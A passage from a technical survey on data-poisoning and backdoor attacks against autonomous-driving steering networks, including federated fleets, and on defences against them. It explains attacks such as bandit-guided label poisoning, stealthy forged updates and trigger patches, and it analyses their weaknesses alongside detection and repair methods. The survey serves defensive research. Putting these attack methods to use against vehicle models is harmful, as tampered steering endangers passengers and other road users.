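An attacker who forges an update chooses the weights directly. With ten equal cars, averaging divides each car's change by ten, but a forger can offset this by sending a change ten times as large. Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, note that a forged update can reproduce the effect of any data poisoning. The reverse isn't true, because normal training on false data can't produce every possible set of weights.

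The two attacks also require different defenses. Secure hardware that proves a car ran the approved training software would make updates much harder to forge, but it would not stop poisoned data, because the approved software would still train on the false steering angles.

Much of the research on false labels in fleets that train a shared model concerns classification. For example, Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification*, study vehicles that change their labels so that the shared network mistakes slippery roads for good ones. A car using that network might then drive too fast.

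### Choosing which angles to poison

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) present ATT_FLAV, an attack on steering, in *Bandit-based data poisoning attack against federated learning for autonomous driving models*. They argue that attacks on classifiers don't carry over directly to a network that outputs an angle. The same weights produce every angle, so even a small attack can disturb the network's output as a whole, which makes the attack easier to notice.

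According to the paper's public abstract, ATT_FLAV poisons one region of the steering labels at a time and uses the results of earlier attacks to choose the region for each round. The abstract doesn't give the number of regions, their width or the attack's measure of success.

The method of choosing, called AR-UCB, belongs to a family of rules for "bandit" problems, named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines has to balance playing the one that has paid best against trying others that might pay more. The standard upper-confidence-bound rule gives each region r a score:

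score = average reward of r + c √(ln t / nᵣ)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, nᵣ is how often the attacker has tried region r, and c sets how much the rule favours regions it has rarely tried. The attacker picks the region with the highest score. This invented example shows the scores after 20 rounds with c = 0.2:

| Label region | Times tried | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
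| Gentle left | 12 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Straight ahead | 5 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Sharp left | 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The rule picks straight ahead next, although gentle left has the better average, because five tries leave more doubt about the true value.

The attacker needs to measure the attack's success after each round. A participating car could do this by testing the new shared network it receives on its own images. The abstract calls the attack "black-box", which would fit an attacker who looks only at the network's outputs. If the server blocked updates that poisoned one region, that region's reward would fall and the rule would select another, even if the attacker knew nothing about the defence. Feedback would be less reliable in a large fleet, where the shared network also changes for many other reasons.

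Wang and colleagues report that ATT_FLAV outperformed baseline poisoning attacks and remained effective against defences. The abstract gives no figures for either claim, including how many degrees the steering moved, and does not name the defences.

### Averages that ignore outliers

Plain averaging has no protection against an extreme update. Suppose five equal cars propose these changes to one weight: 0.10, 0.12, 0.09, 0.11 and 2.00. The mean is 0.484, more than four times what any of the first four cars proposed. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest:

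(0.10 + 0.11 + 0.12) / 3 = 0.11

The table keeps the first four cars and varies the fifth. Without a fifth car, both averages would be 0.105.

| Fifth car | Its change | Mean | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude attacker | 2.00 | 0.484 | 0.110 |
| Careful attacker | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.108 |
| Honest car on mountain roads | 0.60 | 0.204 | 0.110 |

The careful attacker's update survives trimming because it lies within the range of the honest updates, which also limits the harm it can do. In this example, a single attacker can't push the trimmed mean above 0.11, whatever it sends. For ordinary steering, honest cars also correct the network in later rounds, since their recordings contradict the attacker's.

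Honest cars may not reverse an attacker's change to a weight that matters mainly when a trigger is in view. Suppose their own changes to that weight are noise, say −0.01, 0, 0 and 0.01, and the attacker sends 0.01 every round. The trimmed mean is 0.0033 per round. After 30 rounds the weight has moved by 0.10, about as much as a normal update in the first example, although no single update looked unusual.

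*FedWM-Guard* (2026) studies networks that predict how a traffic scene will develop. It assumes this kind of careful attacker, one who knows how the server combines updates, keeps each update within the accepted range and may coordinate several cars over many rounds. The poisoned network still predicts the next moment correctly but makes errors several steps ahead, such as leaving out an obstacle, so a server that tests only short predictions would miss the attack.

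The trimmed mean also discards the update from the honest car on mountain roads, because that car has recorded hairpin bends that the other cars haven't. The shared model then doesn't learn from those bends. The survey *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* (2026) reports that robust averaging resists attacks better than plain averaging but works less well when honest participants have different data. A server could compare mountain cars only with each other, but each group would be smaller, so an attacker would need fewer cars to dominate it.

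### FLStealth

Garg and colleagues tested robust averaging with real driving images. Their network predicts a path of 17 points ahead of the car rather than a steering angle, so it is closer to the later PilotNet than to DAVE-2. They simulated 40 cars, four of them malicious, and trained for 30 rounds with 10 randomly chosen cars in each, so at least one attacker takes part in about 70% of rounds.

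Their FLStealth attack forges updates that make the network worse but look normal. The attacker first trains an honest copy of the network, with weights θ_H. He then trains a malicious copy, θ_B, to minimise

−κ × (prediction error of θ_B) + MSE(θ_H, θ_B)

The first term rewards bad predictions. The second, the mean squared difference between the two sets of weights, keeps the malicious copy close to the honest one. A smaller κ makes the update harder to detect but less harmful.

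The table shows the average test error over the last ten rounds, apparently in metres; lower values are better. In the label attack, malicious cars multiplied the correct path by −100.

| Defence | How it works | No attack | False labels | FLStealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | averages all updates | 3.11 | 7.92 | 342 billion |
| Trimmed mean | drops the two highest and two lowest | 3.16 | 4.02 | 3.3 million |
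| Krum | keeps the one update most like the others | 3.56 | 3.38 | 5.42 |
| Multi-Krum | averages the six most alike | 3.46 | 3.45 | 4.69 |
| PCA Defence | drops four dissimilar updates | 3.26 | 3.40 | 2.2 billion |
| FLTrust | compares updates with one trained by the server | 3.04 | 3.62 | 484 |
| LFR | drops four updates that seem to worsen the combined network | 3.06 | 3.06 | 42.5 |
| Loss Defence | tests each update and drops the four worst | 3.03 | 3.07 | 3.03 |
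| LossFusion | runs LFR and Loss Defence and keeps the better result | 2.99 | 3.04 | 3.09 |

FLStealth is stealthy only towards defences that look for unusual weights, which did badly because the attack keeps the weights close to normal. Loss Defence worked because the server used its own trusted images to test each car's network, and an attack that ruins every prediction is obvious in such a test. Even without a defence, whoever runs the server would notice an error of 342 billion before sending the network to customers.

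LFR measures how the combined network changes when one car is left out. It failed because two malicious updates can partly cancel out, so that removing either one makes the network worse. LFR then keeps both and removes four honest cars instead, which raises the attackers' share of that round from two in ten to two in six.

The experiment favoured the defences in two ways. The team configured them with the correct number of attackers, and it distributed the images randomly, so all the honest cars had similar data. Even so, with no attack, Krum raised the error by 14% and Multi-Krum by 11%. These increases would probably be larger in a real fleet, where some cars drive mostly on motorways and others on mountain roads.

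### The Off-Track Attack

In the same team's Off-Track Attack, the malicious cars plant a backdoor by adding a red square to 30% of their images and bending the recorded path to the right in those frames. Since one car in ten is malicious, about 3% of all training images are poisoned on average. Poisoning all of an attacker's images made its updates easy to spot, but the network couldn't learn the trigger if too few were poisoned.

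Testing each update doesn't help much here, because the server's trusted images don't contain the square and the poisoned network predicts normal paths well. Comparing weights is also less effective, because 70% of each malicious car's data is clean. Garg and colleagues add that a defence has to work in every round. Once one poisoned update gets through, every car starts the next round with some of the backdoor in its network.

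The measured effect was small. With no defence, adding the square to test images raised the average error from 3.19 to 3.52, or about 10%. The rise was 0.39 with FLTrust, 0.20 with LossFusion and 0.06 with Multi-Krum. Garg and colleagues call LossFusion effective against the attack in one place but conclude that no defence effectively countered it. They inspected the predictions of the network trained with Multi-Krum and found that it still reacted to the square. They don't report how much the square disturbs a clean network, so some of the rise may not be due to the poisoning.

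The average error over the whole path can understate a large change at its far end. The attackers altered only the last five of the 17 points. If those five points account for all of the increase in average error when no defence was used, the error at them grew by an average of about 1.1 m.

However, all five points lie more than 80 m ahead, which is over three seconds away at 25 m/s. A car that plans a new path for every frame mainly follows the near part of each path, where the attackers left the labels correct. Each new path could put the turn 80 m ahead again, so the car might never reach it.

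A more realistic test used a photo of a person standing by a road and holding up a computer screen that showed the trigger. The network predicted a path that turned right, away from the correct direction. With the person edited out of the photo, the predicted path looked reasonable. This suggests that the trigger can work outside the digital test set, but the test used only one scene and no car followed the path.

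### SecFedDrive

Kumar and colleagues studied a backdoor in federated steering and a defence against it. They used 39,087 Udacity images, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, and 73,235 images from CARLA. Ten participants trained the network, and the malicious ones added a small patch to their images. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against FADNet, an existing federated driving network, and against SecFedDrive with one or both of its defences.

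| Attackers among ten | FADNet | Image check only | Trigger search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.58% | 32.42% | 4.88% | 1.96% |
| 3 | 98.25% | 33.65% | 5.01% | 2.04% |
| 5 | 99.73% | 33.84% | 5.43% | 2.10% |

A single attacker was almost as effective as five. The attack barely changed FADNet's test loss on clean images. On the Udacity data, the loss was 0.107 without attackers and between 0.097 and 0.106 with them.

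These percentages are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state how far the steering angle had to move for an attack to count as a success. The test loss is also unclear. If it is a mean squared error in the usual Udacity units, a loss of 0.10 is worse than always steering straight ahead, which scores about 0.07. It may instead be the square root of that error, which would make the network much better.

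The image check compares each frame with the previous one and removes frames that differ too much. It can catch a patch that suddenly appears, but a patch that stays in the same place would cause little difference between frames. Kumar and colleagues also admit that a squirrel running into the road might set off a false alarm.

The trigger search uses Neural Cleanse, which looks for the smallest image change that forces a network to give a chosen answer. If a very small change is enough, the network may have a backdoor. Kumar and colleagues set it up for a classifier but don't explain how they adapted it to a continuous steering angle.

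Their rule for finding malicious cars also seems to have a sign error. It gives each car the score

(size of its smallest trigger − fleet average) / standard deviation

and flags high scores, but a backdoor should make the trigger unusually small and the score negative. Even with the sign corrected, the score becomes less useful as the number of attackers grows. If honest and malicious cars form two tight groups, one attacker in ten is 3 standard deviations from the average. Five attackers are only 1 away, the same distance as the honest cars on the other side. The low success rates with five attackers therefore probably come from another part of the defence, which removes suspicious units from the network and retrains it.

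A more basic problem is that part of the defence runs in the cars. Each car checks its images before local training and reports its own smallest trigger to the server. This can protect an honest owner whose images someone else has altered, but an attacker who controls the car's software can skip the check and report a false result.

### Letting the cars check each other

FALCON, a newer defence described in *Robust Federated Learning Frameworks Against Data Flipping Threats in Autonomous Vehicles* (Ben Chaabene, 2026), has three parts. Each car checks itself, the cars hold a vote that takes each car's past behaviour into account, and a neural network on the server looks for suspicious patterns in how the cars relate to one another.

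He tested it with three participants and PiCar model vehicles. Without the defence, one malicious participant that was available for most of the training lowered overall accuracy by 20% and recall, the share of the targeted class that the network recognised, by more than 25%. FALCON identified over 90% of the malicious updates and cut the attack's success rate to below 5%.

These attacks swapped class labels, which is a cruder change than shifting a steering angle by 2°. With three participants and one attacker, the honest cars also had a majority. A vote could fail if an attacker controlled most of the cars, or if honest cars on ordinary roads outvoted an honest car on unusual ones.

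### Does any carmaker train steering this way?

No carmaker appears to have said publicly that it uses federated learning in customers' cars to train a steering network. Garg and colleagues report that companies such as Toyota and Ford are exploring the method for other tasks, including object detection and predicting turn signals.

The clearest evidence of industrial use of federated learning comes from NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training*. The company uses a federated platform to train autonomous-vehicle models on data from several countries, partly because privacy laws restrict moving recordings across borders. The platform has been in production for over a year, and about 30 data scientists use it. It is unclear from NVIDIA's description whether any of the models steer a car.

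The participants are a few sites with very large datasets, so the owner of a single car couldn't send a forged update. An insider at one of the sites might be able to, and would control a much larger share of the data than the owner of one car in a fleet would.

NVIDIA also uses cyclic weight transfer, in which one site trains the network and then passes the weights to the next. There are no simultaneous updates to average, so a trimmed mean or Krum can't be applied in the usual way. An attacker at the last site could change the finished network without any other site's training diluting the change. Training at later sites might weaken a backdoor planted at an earlier one, but the language-model experiments suggest it might not remove the backdoor quickly. A company using this method could save a copy of the network before each site's turn and test the network on trusted recordings afterward,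 which would make a bad update easier to trace and undo.

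## Finding and removing poisoned data and backdoors

A developer can look for poisoning in the recordings before training, in the finished network, or in the camera images while the car drives. Checking the recordings is the most useful, because a false steering angle does no harm if the developer removes it before training. A backdoor in a finished network is much harder to find.

### Signed recordings

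A digital signature lets a developer check whether anyone has changed a recording since the car made it. The logger computes a short fingerprint of each image together with its steering angle and time, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. In a dataset like sullyfchen's, an attacker would only have to change one angle in a text file, but if the recordings were signed, that change would alter the fingerprint and the signature would no longer match. Including the previous fingerprint in each new one also lets a developer detect a deleted frame.

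The signature reveals only changes made after signing. If someone tampers with the steering sensor or sends false messages on the CAN bus, the logger signs the false angle. It also signs a genuine image of an attacker's billboard. Later processing steps create new labels, such as corrected angles for side cameras and paths that people mark by hand, so each step needs its own signature and a record of its inputs.

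Such records of origin, called provenance, also help after an attack. If one logger turns out to have supplied false steering angles, the developer can look up all its clips, including those that look correct, and every network trained on them.

### Checking each angle against the car's movement

A car's movement gives a second measurement of its steering. Most cars have a sensor for the yaw rate, the speed at which the car's heading changes. Rearranging the bicycle model for small angles gives

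δ ≈ L × yaw rate / v

where δ is the road-wheel angle, L the wheelbase and v the speed.

In one frame, the example car, which has a wheelbase of 2.8 m, was travelling at 10 m/s and turning at 7.2° per second, or 0.126 radians per second. The formula gives a wheel angle of 2.8 × 0.126 / 10 = 0.035 radians, or 2°. If an attacker has added 4° to the label, the recorded angle is 6°. With its wheels at 6°, the car would have turned at about 21° per second, three times the measured rate, so either the label is false or a sensor is faulty.

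This comparison can be much stricter than comparing a frame with similar frames, because drivers may steer differently on the same road, but each car has to move the way its wheels point. If clean angles differ from the formula with a standard deviation of 0.3°, a limit of 1° would reject only about 30 of the 33,608 clean frames in the centre-camera Udacity set. It would also catch almost every 4° backdoor label, however rare the trigger.

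The formula is less reliable at very low and high speeds. A yaw-rate error of 0.3° per second changes the calculated angle by 0.08° at 10 m/s but by 0.42° at 2 m/s, and the formula can't be used at a standstill. At high speed the tyres slip sideways, and most cars need more steering than the formula gives. A car that needs an extra 2.5° for each g of sideways acceleration would need 1° of steering in a bend of 320 m radius at 25 m/s. The formula gives only 0.5°, so an unpoisoned label would look twice as large as it should. The developer has to measure this correction for each type of car.

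A steady offset of 0.5° would pass a 1° limit in most frames. It would show up in the average difference over a long drive, because errors in left and right bends roughly cancel. A misaligned sensor would produce the same average, but the developer should correct the labels in either case.

An attacker with full access to the logger could also falsify the yaw rate. In the example, the false rate would add up to a 43° turn over two seconds, while the car really turned 14°. Satellite positioning or the camera images would reveal the discrepancy. With a camera that covers 60° in 640 pixels, distant scenery should move sideways about 4 pixels per frame at the true rate and 11 at the false one. Measuring the turn from the images also reveals a delay between the video and the steering log, which comparing two logs from the same computer would not.

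It is unclear whether anyone has tested this check on deliberately poisoned steering data. The figures here are calculations for a hypothetical car. A proper test would count how many poisoned labels the check finds and how many unpoisoned frames it rejects, especially in sharp bends and on slippery roads.

The check can't detect clean-label poisoning, because the steering angle is correct. It would pass a frame with a red square in the corner, a recording of a real swerve that an attacker had staged, and the images that Han and colleagues designed to change when shrunk. To find such poison, a developer has to search the shrunken images. A computer can easily find an identical patch in the same position in many unrelated frames, but a real roadside sign is much harder to find because its size and angle change from frame to frame.

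### Filters that drop high-error samples

Another way to clean a dataset is to train a model on it and remove the samples that the model predicts badly. Jagielski and colleagues proposed a well-known version, TRIM, in 2018. As Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe it, TRIM repeatedly looks for the part of the data that the model can fit with the least error:

minimise Σ (f(xᵢ, w) − yᵢ)², summed over the samples kept

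where w stands for the model's weights and the developer decides how many samples to keep. The computer fits the model, keeps the samples with the smallest errors, fits the model again to those, and repeats until the selection stops changing.

The table shows what this procedure would do to a group of similar steering frames whose unpoisoned angles have a standard deviation of 1°. In the first two rows, the developer knows exactly what share of the labels is false and drops that share.

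| Change to the labels | Shift without a filter | Shift after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% by 10° | 0.5° | 0° |
| 25% by 2° | 0.5° | 0.2° |
| 100% by 0.5° | 0.5° | 0.5° |

With 25% of the labels off by 2°, the filter keeps about 40% of the false labels and discards 13% of the correct ones, because the two groups overlap. If correct angles varied by only 0.2°, the filter could separate the two groups almost perfectly. It can't remove a constant offset in either case, because no label stands out from the rest.

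Error filters also have trouble with backdoors. Once a network has learned the trigger, it predicts the false labels well, so a filter has to work early in training or use a model that hasn't learned the trigger. Clean-label samples may never have large errors, but unpoisoned frames from sharp bends often do. A developer who drops the 5% of frames with the largest errors may therefore lose most of a scene type that makes up 3% of the data.

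In *Backdoor attacks in federated learning with regression*, Simonov (2024) tested a simple error filter on backdoored linear models that predicted house prices and doses of the drug warfarin. The filter divided each prediction error by its expected size and flagged unusually large results. The trigger was a combination of ordinary input values, so the attacker changed only the labels. Simonov scored the filter with F1, which combines the share of flagged samples that were poisoned and the share of poisoned samples that were flagged. A perfect score is 1.

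On the warfarin data, the score was 0.98 when 2.9% of the samples were poisoned, 0.79 at 3.6% and 0.70 at 6.9%. With more poison, the model's predictions moved towards the false labels, so the errors on those samples shrank. Moving each label halfway to the maximum, instead of all the way, made little difference, with a score of 0.69 at 6.9%. This result is relevant to triggers that add an angle to the normal steering, because in both cases the false label depends on the correct one. Simonov also warns that deleting every flagged sample can leave the model without data for that region of the inputs.

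The table compares the checks available before training.

| Alteration | Signed recordings | Yaw-rate check | Error filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° added to 5% of the angles in storage | detect it | detects it | detects it |
| 0.5° added to every angle by a tampered sensor | miss it | detects it only on average | misses it |
| Trigger and false angle added in storage | detect it | detects it | detects it only before the network learns the trigger |
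| Trigger added in storage, angles correct | detect it | misses it | usually misses it |
| Billboard placed beside the road | miss it | misses it | usually misses it |
| Curves deleted from storage | detect it if the chain is intact at upload | misses it | misses it |

### Poison that looks like ordinary data

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed an attack specifically to avoid standing out. Earlier attacks on regression mostly tried to do as much damage as possible. Theirs chooses the poisoned samples to

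maximise α × (error on clean data) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection)

after scaling both terms to similar sizes. With α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage. With α = 0.1, avoiding detection matters most.

The risk term uses two lines, which lie one standard deviation above and below the line that fits the clean data. It multiplies the poisoned samples' average squared error from one line by their average squared error from the other, which draws the samples towards one of the two lines. Samples near either line are close enough to the clean data to look clean but still pull the model to one side. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence.

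The experiments used four tables of numbers, covering loans, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use, each with 253 to 9,868 training samples. The team poisoned up to 45% of the data and averaged each result over ten random splits. The defences included TRIM, the Huber loss and SEVER, which removes samples that push the model's weights in an unusual direction.

At α = 0.1, most of these defences made linear models less accurate than they were with no defence. At α = 1, some helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned. The defences generally did even worse on small neural networks with two hidden layers.

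The settings may explain part of this failure. The team set the defences that need a fixed quota to reject 40% of all samples, whatever the true share of poison. If 5% of the samples are poisoned, such a filter must discard good samples that make up at least 35% of the dataset. A developer who doesn't know the true share faces the same problem, but could choose a lower quota.

Staying hidden would also limit the attacker's effect on steering more than in these datasets. If the unpoisoned steering angles for similar frames have a standard deviation of 0.2°, and the attacker moves 45% of the labels by that amount, the average shifts by only 0.09°. To shift the average by 0.5°, the attacker would have to move those labels by more than a degree, far outside the normal spread. This calculation leaves out attacks that also alter the images, as the attack discussed here altered the inputs, so the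 true limit on the shift could be higher.

The team's own defence, BayesClean, fits a linear model that gives a prediction and its uncertainty, σ. Poisoned samples that are inconsistent with the clean ones increase σ. The defence accepts labels within 0.5σ of the prediction, flags those between 0.5σ and 1.5σ for inspection, and rejects the rest. It does not require an estimate of how much data is poisoned.

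BayesClean beat most other defences when more than 20–30% of the data was poisoned, including in stealthy attacks, and was competitive at lower levels. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned samples when they made up 24% of the data, even though it was given the correct share, while BayesClean still worked at 30%. Another method, DUTI, used a small set of trusted samples and did well on three datasets, but it did poorly on house prices, where it had only eight trusted samples.

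BayesClean would need changes to work for steering. The experiments also removed the flagged samples, and if errors follow a bell curve, only 38% of honest samples lie within 0.5σ. The printed rule compares absolute values, so if the predicted turn were 2° to the right, it would accept a label of 2° to the left. A linear model also can't predict steering well from raw pixels, so the defence would have to use features from a trained network, which may itself be poisoned.

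### Why testing every possible target fails

When the training data is unavailable or has passed every check, the developer can examine the trained network. Neural Cleanse, a standard method for classifiers, tests each class as a possible target and reports a backdoor if images need a much smaller change to be assigned to one class than to the others. Kumar and colleagues built it into SecFedDrive.

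A steering network has no list of classes to search. The developer could divide the range from −25° to 25° into 50 steps, but the outlier test would still be unreliable because neighbouring angles need almost the same image change, and a slight change to the lane markings can legitimately move the steering by a degree.

*Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* adapted Neural Cleanse to search for the target value as well as the image change, and tested it on networks that estimate where a person is looking. Results were measured by ROC-AUC, where 1 means that the method ranks every backdoored network as more suspicious than every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The adapted method scored 0.94 on one attack, which slightly warps the image, and 0.27, 0.30 and 0.005 on three others. A score of 0.005 means that it ranked nearly every clean network as more suspicious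 than the backdoored ones, and reversing the ranking would correct this but make the method fail on the warping attack.

FeatureRE, a method that looks for a few compromised units inside the network, scored between 0.545 and 0.73. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a few strongly activated units can decide the result. In a regression network, all the units in the last hidden layer contribute to the output, and a backdoor may involve all of them.

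### How DRMGuard looks for a trigger

The same paper introduced DRMGuard in 2024 as a defence for image-based regression. To use it, the developer needs the trained network and a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, but not the poisoned data.

DRMGuard trains a second network, the generator, to alter the clean images. If the suspect network has a backdoor with a fixed target, some small alteration should make it give nearly the same output for every image. DRMGuard therefore trains the generator to minimise the variance of the suspect network's outputs, which does not require knowing the target.

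Low variance alone isn't enough, so the method also uses what happens inside the network. The last layer turns a list of feature values h into an output:

y = w · h + b = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos α + b

Here w and b are fixed weights, and α is now the angle between the lists h and w, treated as arrows, not a steering angle. In networks with known backdoors, the variance of α on triggered images was less than a tenth of its variance on clean images for all four attacks and both datasets the researchers examined. The length of h showed no consistent pattern. When α is close to 90°, cos α is close to zero, so the length of h hardly affects the output.

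The generator therefore minimises

λ₁ × (variance of outputs) + (average change to the images) + λ₂ × (variance of α on altered images / variance on clean images)

For gaze, λ₁ is 20 and λ₂ is 800. Without the last term, the method flagged every network as backdoored, including the clean ones.

In early versions of the search, the generator smeared the person's eyes instead of recovering the trigger, because smearing them also made the outputs alike. The researchers therefore calculated how strongly each pixel affected the output and limited how much the generator could change the most influential ones. Without this step, DRMGuard again flagged all the clean networks.

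DRMGuard reports a backdoor if the average change is less than 3% of the summed pixel values of the brightest clean image. Training the generator takes about 16 minutes.

### Results and a successor

*SecureGaze* (Du, Jia and Liu, 2025), by the same researchers, develops the method further and tests it on more networks and with real objects as triggers. Neither system has results for steering; the tests covered gaze and the direction of a person's head.

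| System and test | Backdoored networks found | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DRMGuard, MPIIFaceGaze (gaze), each of four attacks | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| DRMGuard, the same data, larger test | 29 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| DRMGuard, the same data, smaller network design | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DRMGuard, ColumbiaGaze (gaze) | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DRMGuard, Biwi (head direction) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
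| DRMGuard, Pandora (head direction) | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| SecureGaze, MPIIFaceGaze, each of five attacks | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| SecureGaze, GazeCapture (gaze), each of five attacks | 19 or 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| SecureGaze, XGaze, Biwi and Pandora, each | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than in these balanced tests. If one network in 100 has a backdoor and the method flags 15% of clean ones, a developer who tests 100 networks gets about 15 false alarms for the one backdoored network. The fixed threshold causes some false alarms. In the four-attack test, DRMGuard's ROC-AUC was 1, so a better threshold would have separated all the backdoored networks from the clean ones. SecureGaze's threshold came from ten clean gaze networks, and the team raised it from 3% to 5% for head direction. A steering developer would have to train several networks on trusted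 data to set a new threshold.

Du and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defence and trains the backdoored network to keep the variance of α normal. A strong version of this attack reduced SecureGaze's accuracy from 92.5% to 67.5%. If SecureGaze flagged the same three clean networks as before, it found only 10 of the 20 backdoored ones.

They consider this attack ineffective because the triggered outputs were now 10.8° from the attacker's target on average. But the outputs were also 12.8° from the correct gaze direction, compared with 16° in the ordinary attack. An attacker who only wants a car to leave its lane doesn't need to hit an exact angle, so a comparable result in steering could still be dangerous.

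### Would it work on a steering network?

The reasoning about features is weaker for steering networks because they have a single output. Gaze models have two outputs and head-direction models have three, while a DAVE-2 type network calculates one output from ten features. To keep that output constant, a backdoor only has to fix one weighted sum of the features, so their individual values can vary, and a change in the length of h can offset a change in the angle α. The angles might still cluster in a real backdoored steering network, but someone would have to measure them to find out.

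The developer would also need clean test images that show many different bends. On straight roads, an unpoisoned network gives nearly the same output for every frame, so the variance is low before the generator changes anything.

The generator could also find a new shortcut by erasing lane markings instead of smearing eyes. Suppose the markings cover 2% of an image with an average brightness of 0.5, and the generator darkens them from 1 to 0.4. The change is 0.02 × 0.6 / 0.5, or 2.4% of the image's total brightness, which is below the 3% threshold. If a clean network then steered straight in every frame, DRMGuard would wrongly report a backdoor. The limit on influential pixels might prevent this, but it was designed for faces.

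A trigger that adds an offset is a more basic problem, because the outputs no longer agree. Here are four frames with two kinds of trigger:

| Output | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | −4° | −1° | 1° | 4° | 8.5 |
| Trigger sets the angle to 4° | 4° | 4° | 4° | 4° | 0 |
| Trigger adds 4° | 0° | 3° | 5° | 8° | 8.5 |

The offset leaves the variance unchanged, so the search has no basis for selecting the real trigger. The variance of α may not fall either. This kind of backdoor is fairly likely in networks trained on side-camera images.

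A better search for steering would compare each altered image with its original and minimise the variance of the difference in steering angle, f(x′) − f(x). That variance is zero for the offset in the table. The search must also require a minimum average shift, such as 1°, because leaving every image unchanged would also give zero variance. Defenders would again need clean networks to measure how much an image normally has to change to produce that shift, since a false lane line drawn across every image might move any network's steering.

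Du and colleagues caution that their fixed threshold may also fail when the trigger covers much of the image, as a billboard can when a car is close to it.

### Monitoring images while the car drives

A run-time monitor is designed to detect a trigger before the car acts on it. For classifiers, STRIP blends the incoming image with several others and checks whether the predicted class stays the same. A steering version could measure how much the angle varies between blends. A trigger that fixes the angle would make it vary unusually little, but one that adds an offset to the angle wouldn't.

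A different monitor could hide one part of the image at a time. If hiding a roadside sign returns the steering to normal, the sign is suspicious. This could work for both kinds of trigger, though hiding a real lane marking also changes the steering.

Both methods need many extra calculations. Du and colleagues report that one pass through ResNet18, a common image network, takes 12 milliseconds. At 20 frames per second, testing 20 blends per frame would take 4.8 seconds of computing for every second of driving, unless the computer processed many images together. For this reason, the two gaze papers look for the backdoor before the network goes into use rather than at run time.

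False alarms are the harder problem. At 20 frames per second, a monitor checks 72,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 72 false alarms an hour. If the car brakes or hands over control at every alarm, the monitor is itself dangerous, and an attacker could set it off with odd-looking objects.

Waiting for ten suspicious frames in a row would remove isolated false alarms but take half a second. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 25 m/s with a 0.5° steering error had to begin correcting within 0.66 seconds to stay in its lane. Successive frames are also nearly identical, so one harmless object can set off ten alarms in a row.

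Comparing the steering angle with the yaw rate doesn't help detect a backdoor, because the car turns as commanded even when the command is wrong. A monitor may be more useful for collecting evidence. The car could save suspicious frames and keep driving while an independent check guards against lane departure. If frames from many cars show the same unusual object, the developer can test the network on it.

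### Repairing the network

DRMGuard repairs a network by fine-tuning it on clean images and on copies that the generator has altered to imitate the trigger. Both have the correct labels, so the network learns to ignore the alteration. The table compares DRMGuard with other repair methods after the image-warping attack on gaze estimation. The error is the average distance between the predicted and correct gaze directions on triggered images.

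| Repair | Error with the trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 15.9° |
| Pruning inactive units | 16.8° |
| Pruning sensitive units | 13.1° |
| Fine-tuning on clean images only | 4.3° |
| DRMGuard | 3.3° |

Fine-tuning on clean images produced most of the improvement on triggered images, without any knowledge of the trigger. After either kind of fine-tuning, the network's error on triggered images was still above 2.3°, its error on clean images before the repair.

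Pruning switches off the units that seem responsible for a backdoor. It worked poorly on gaze estimation, and the structure of a steering network suggests a similar problem. The steering output is a weighted sum of the units' activations plus a constant. If a unit normally adds between 1° and 3° depending on the road, switching it off removes that contribution from every frame. Adding 2° to the constant would correct the average, but the steering would still be up to 1° wrong in some scenes.

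SecureGaze also worked against a physical trigger, a strip of white tape on the face. Before the repair, the gaze estimates for four people wearing the tape were within 2° of the attacker's target on average. After the repair, the estimates followed each person's real gaze again. The search took 12 minutes and the repair took 100 seconds.

The repair results in both gaze papers give errors only for triggered images, so they don't show how much the repair reduces accuracy on ordinary images. For steering, that loss could be serious. For both systems, the researchers fine-tuned with a tenth of the dataset. A tenth of Udacity's centre-camera frames is less than three minutes of driving and might include few sharp bends or no night driving. Fine-tuning on it could make steering worse in those conditions. The developer should compare the old and new networks separately on bends, at night and in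 rain, and then in closed-loop driving.

A repair that removes the reconstructed trigger may leave another one. It may also fail against an attack designed to survive further training, such as the one in *Inject Once Survive Later*. Retraining from new starting weights, without any data from the suspect source, is safer if the developer can identify that source. But if a supplier provided 5% of all recordings and 60% of the snow recordings, the developer would need to replace the lost snow recordings or keep the car from steering itself in snow.

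## Proving a limit on the damage

Detection and repair can fail against an attack that their designers didn't foresee. A certified bound is a proven upper limit on the harm that any attack within a stated poisoning budget can do. For steering, it might guarantee that changing any 300 labels by up to 0.01 each will keep the predicted angle for one image between 1.8° and 2.4°.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, argue that defences without a proven limit on the damage have a fatal weakness because attackers can adapt to them, often with little effort. A defence that survives known attacks may therefore still fail against new ones. If the strongest attack a developer tries moves the steering by 0.2° and a certificate proves a limit of 0.6°, the worst possible attack moves it by between 0.2° and 0.6°. A wide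 gap between the two numbers can mean that the attacks tried were weak or that the proven limit was higher than necessary.

A developer doesn't need to know which labels are false to use a certificate. Suppose an attacker has already changed 300 labels by up to 0.01. The clean dataset differs from the poisoned one by those same 300 changes, so the certificate covers it too. The network that clean training would have produced must therefore give an angle within the certified range. A certified limit on test error does require correct test labels, because it compares the angle with the recorded label.

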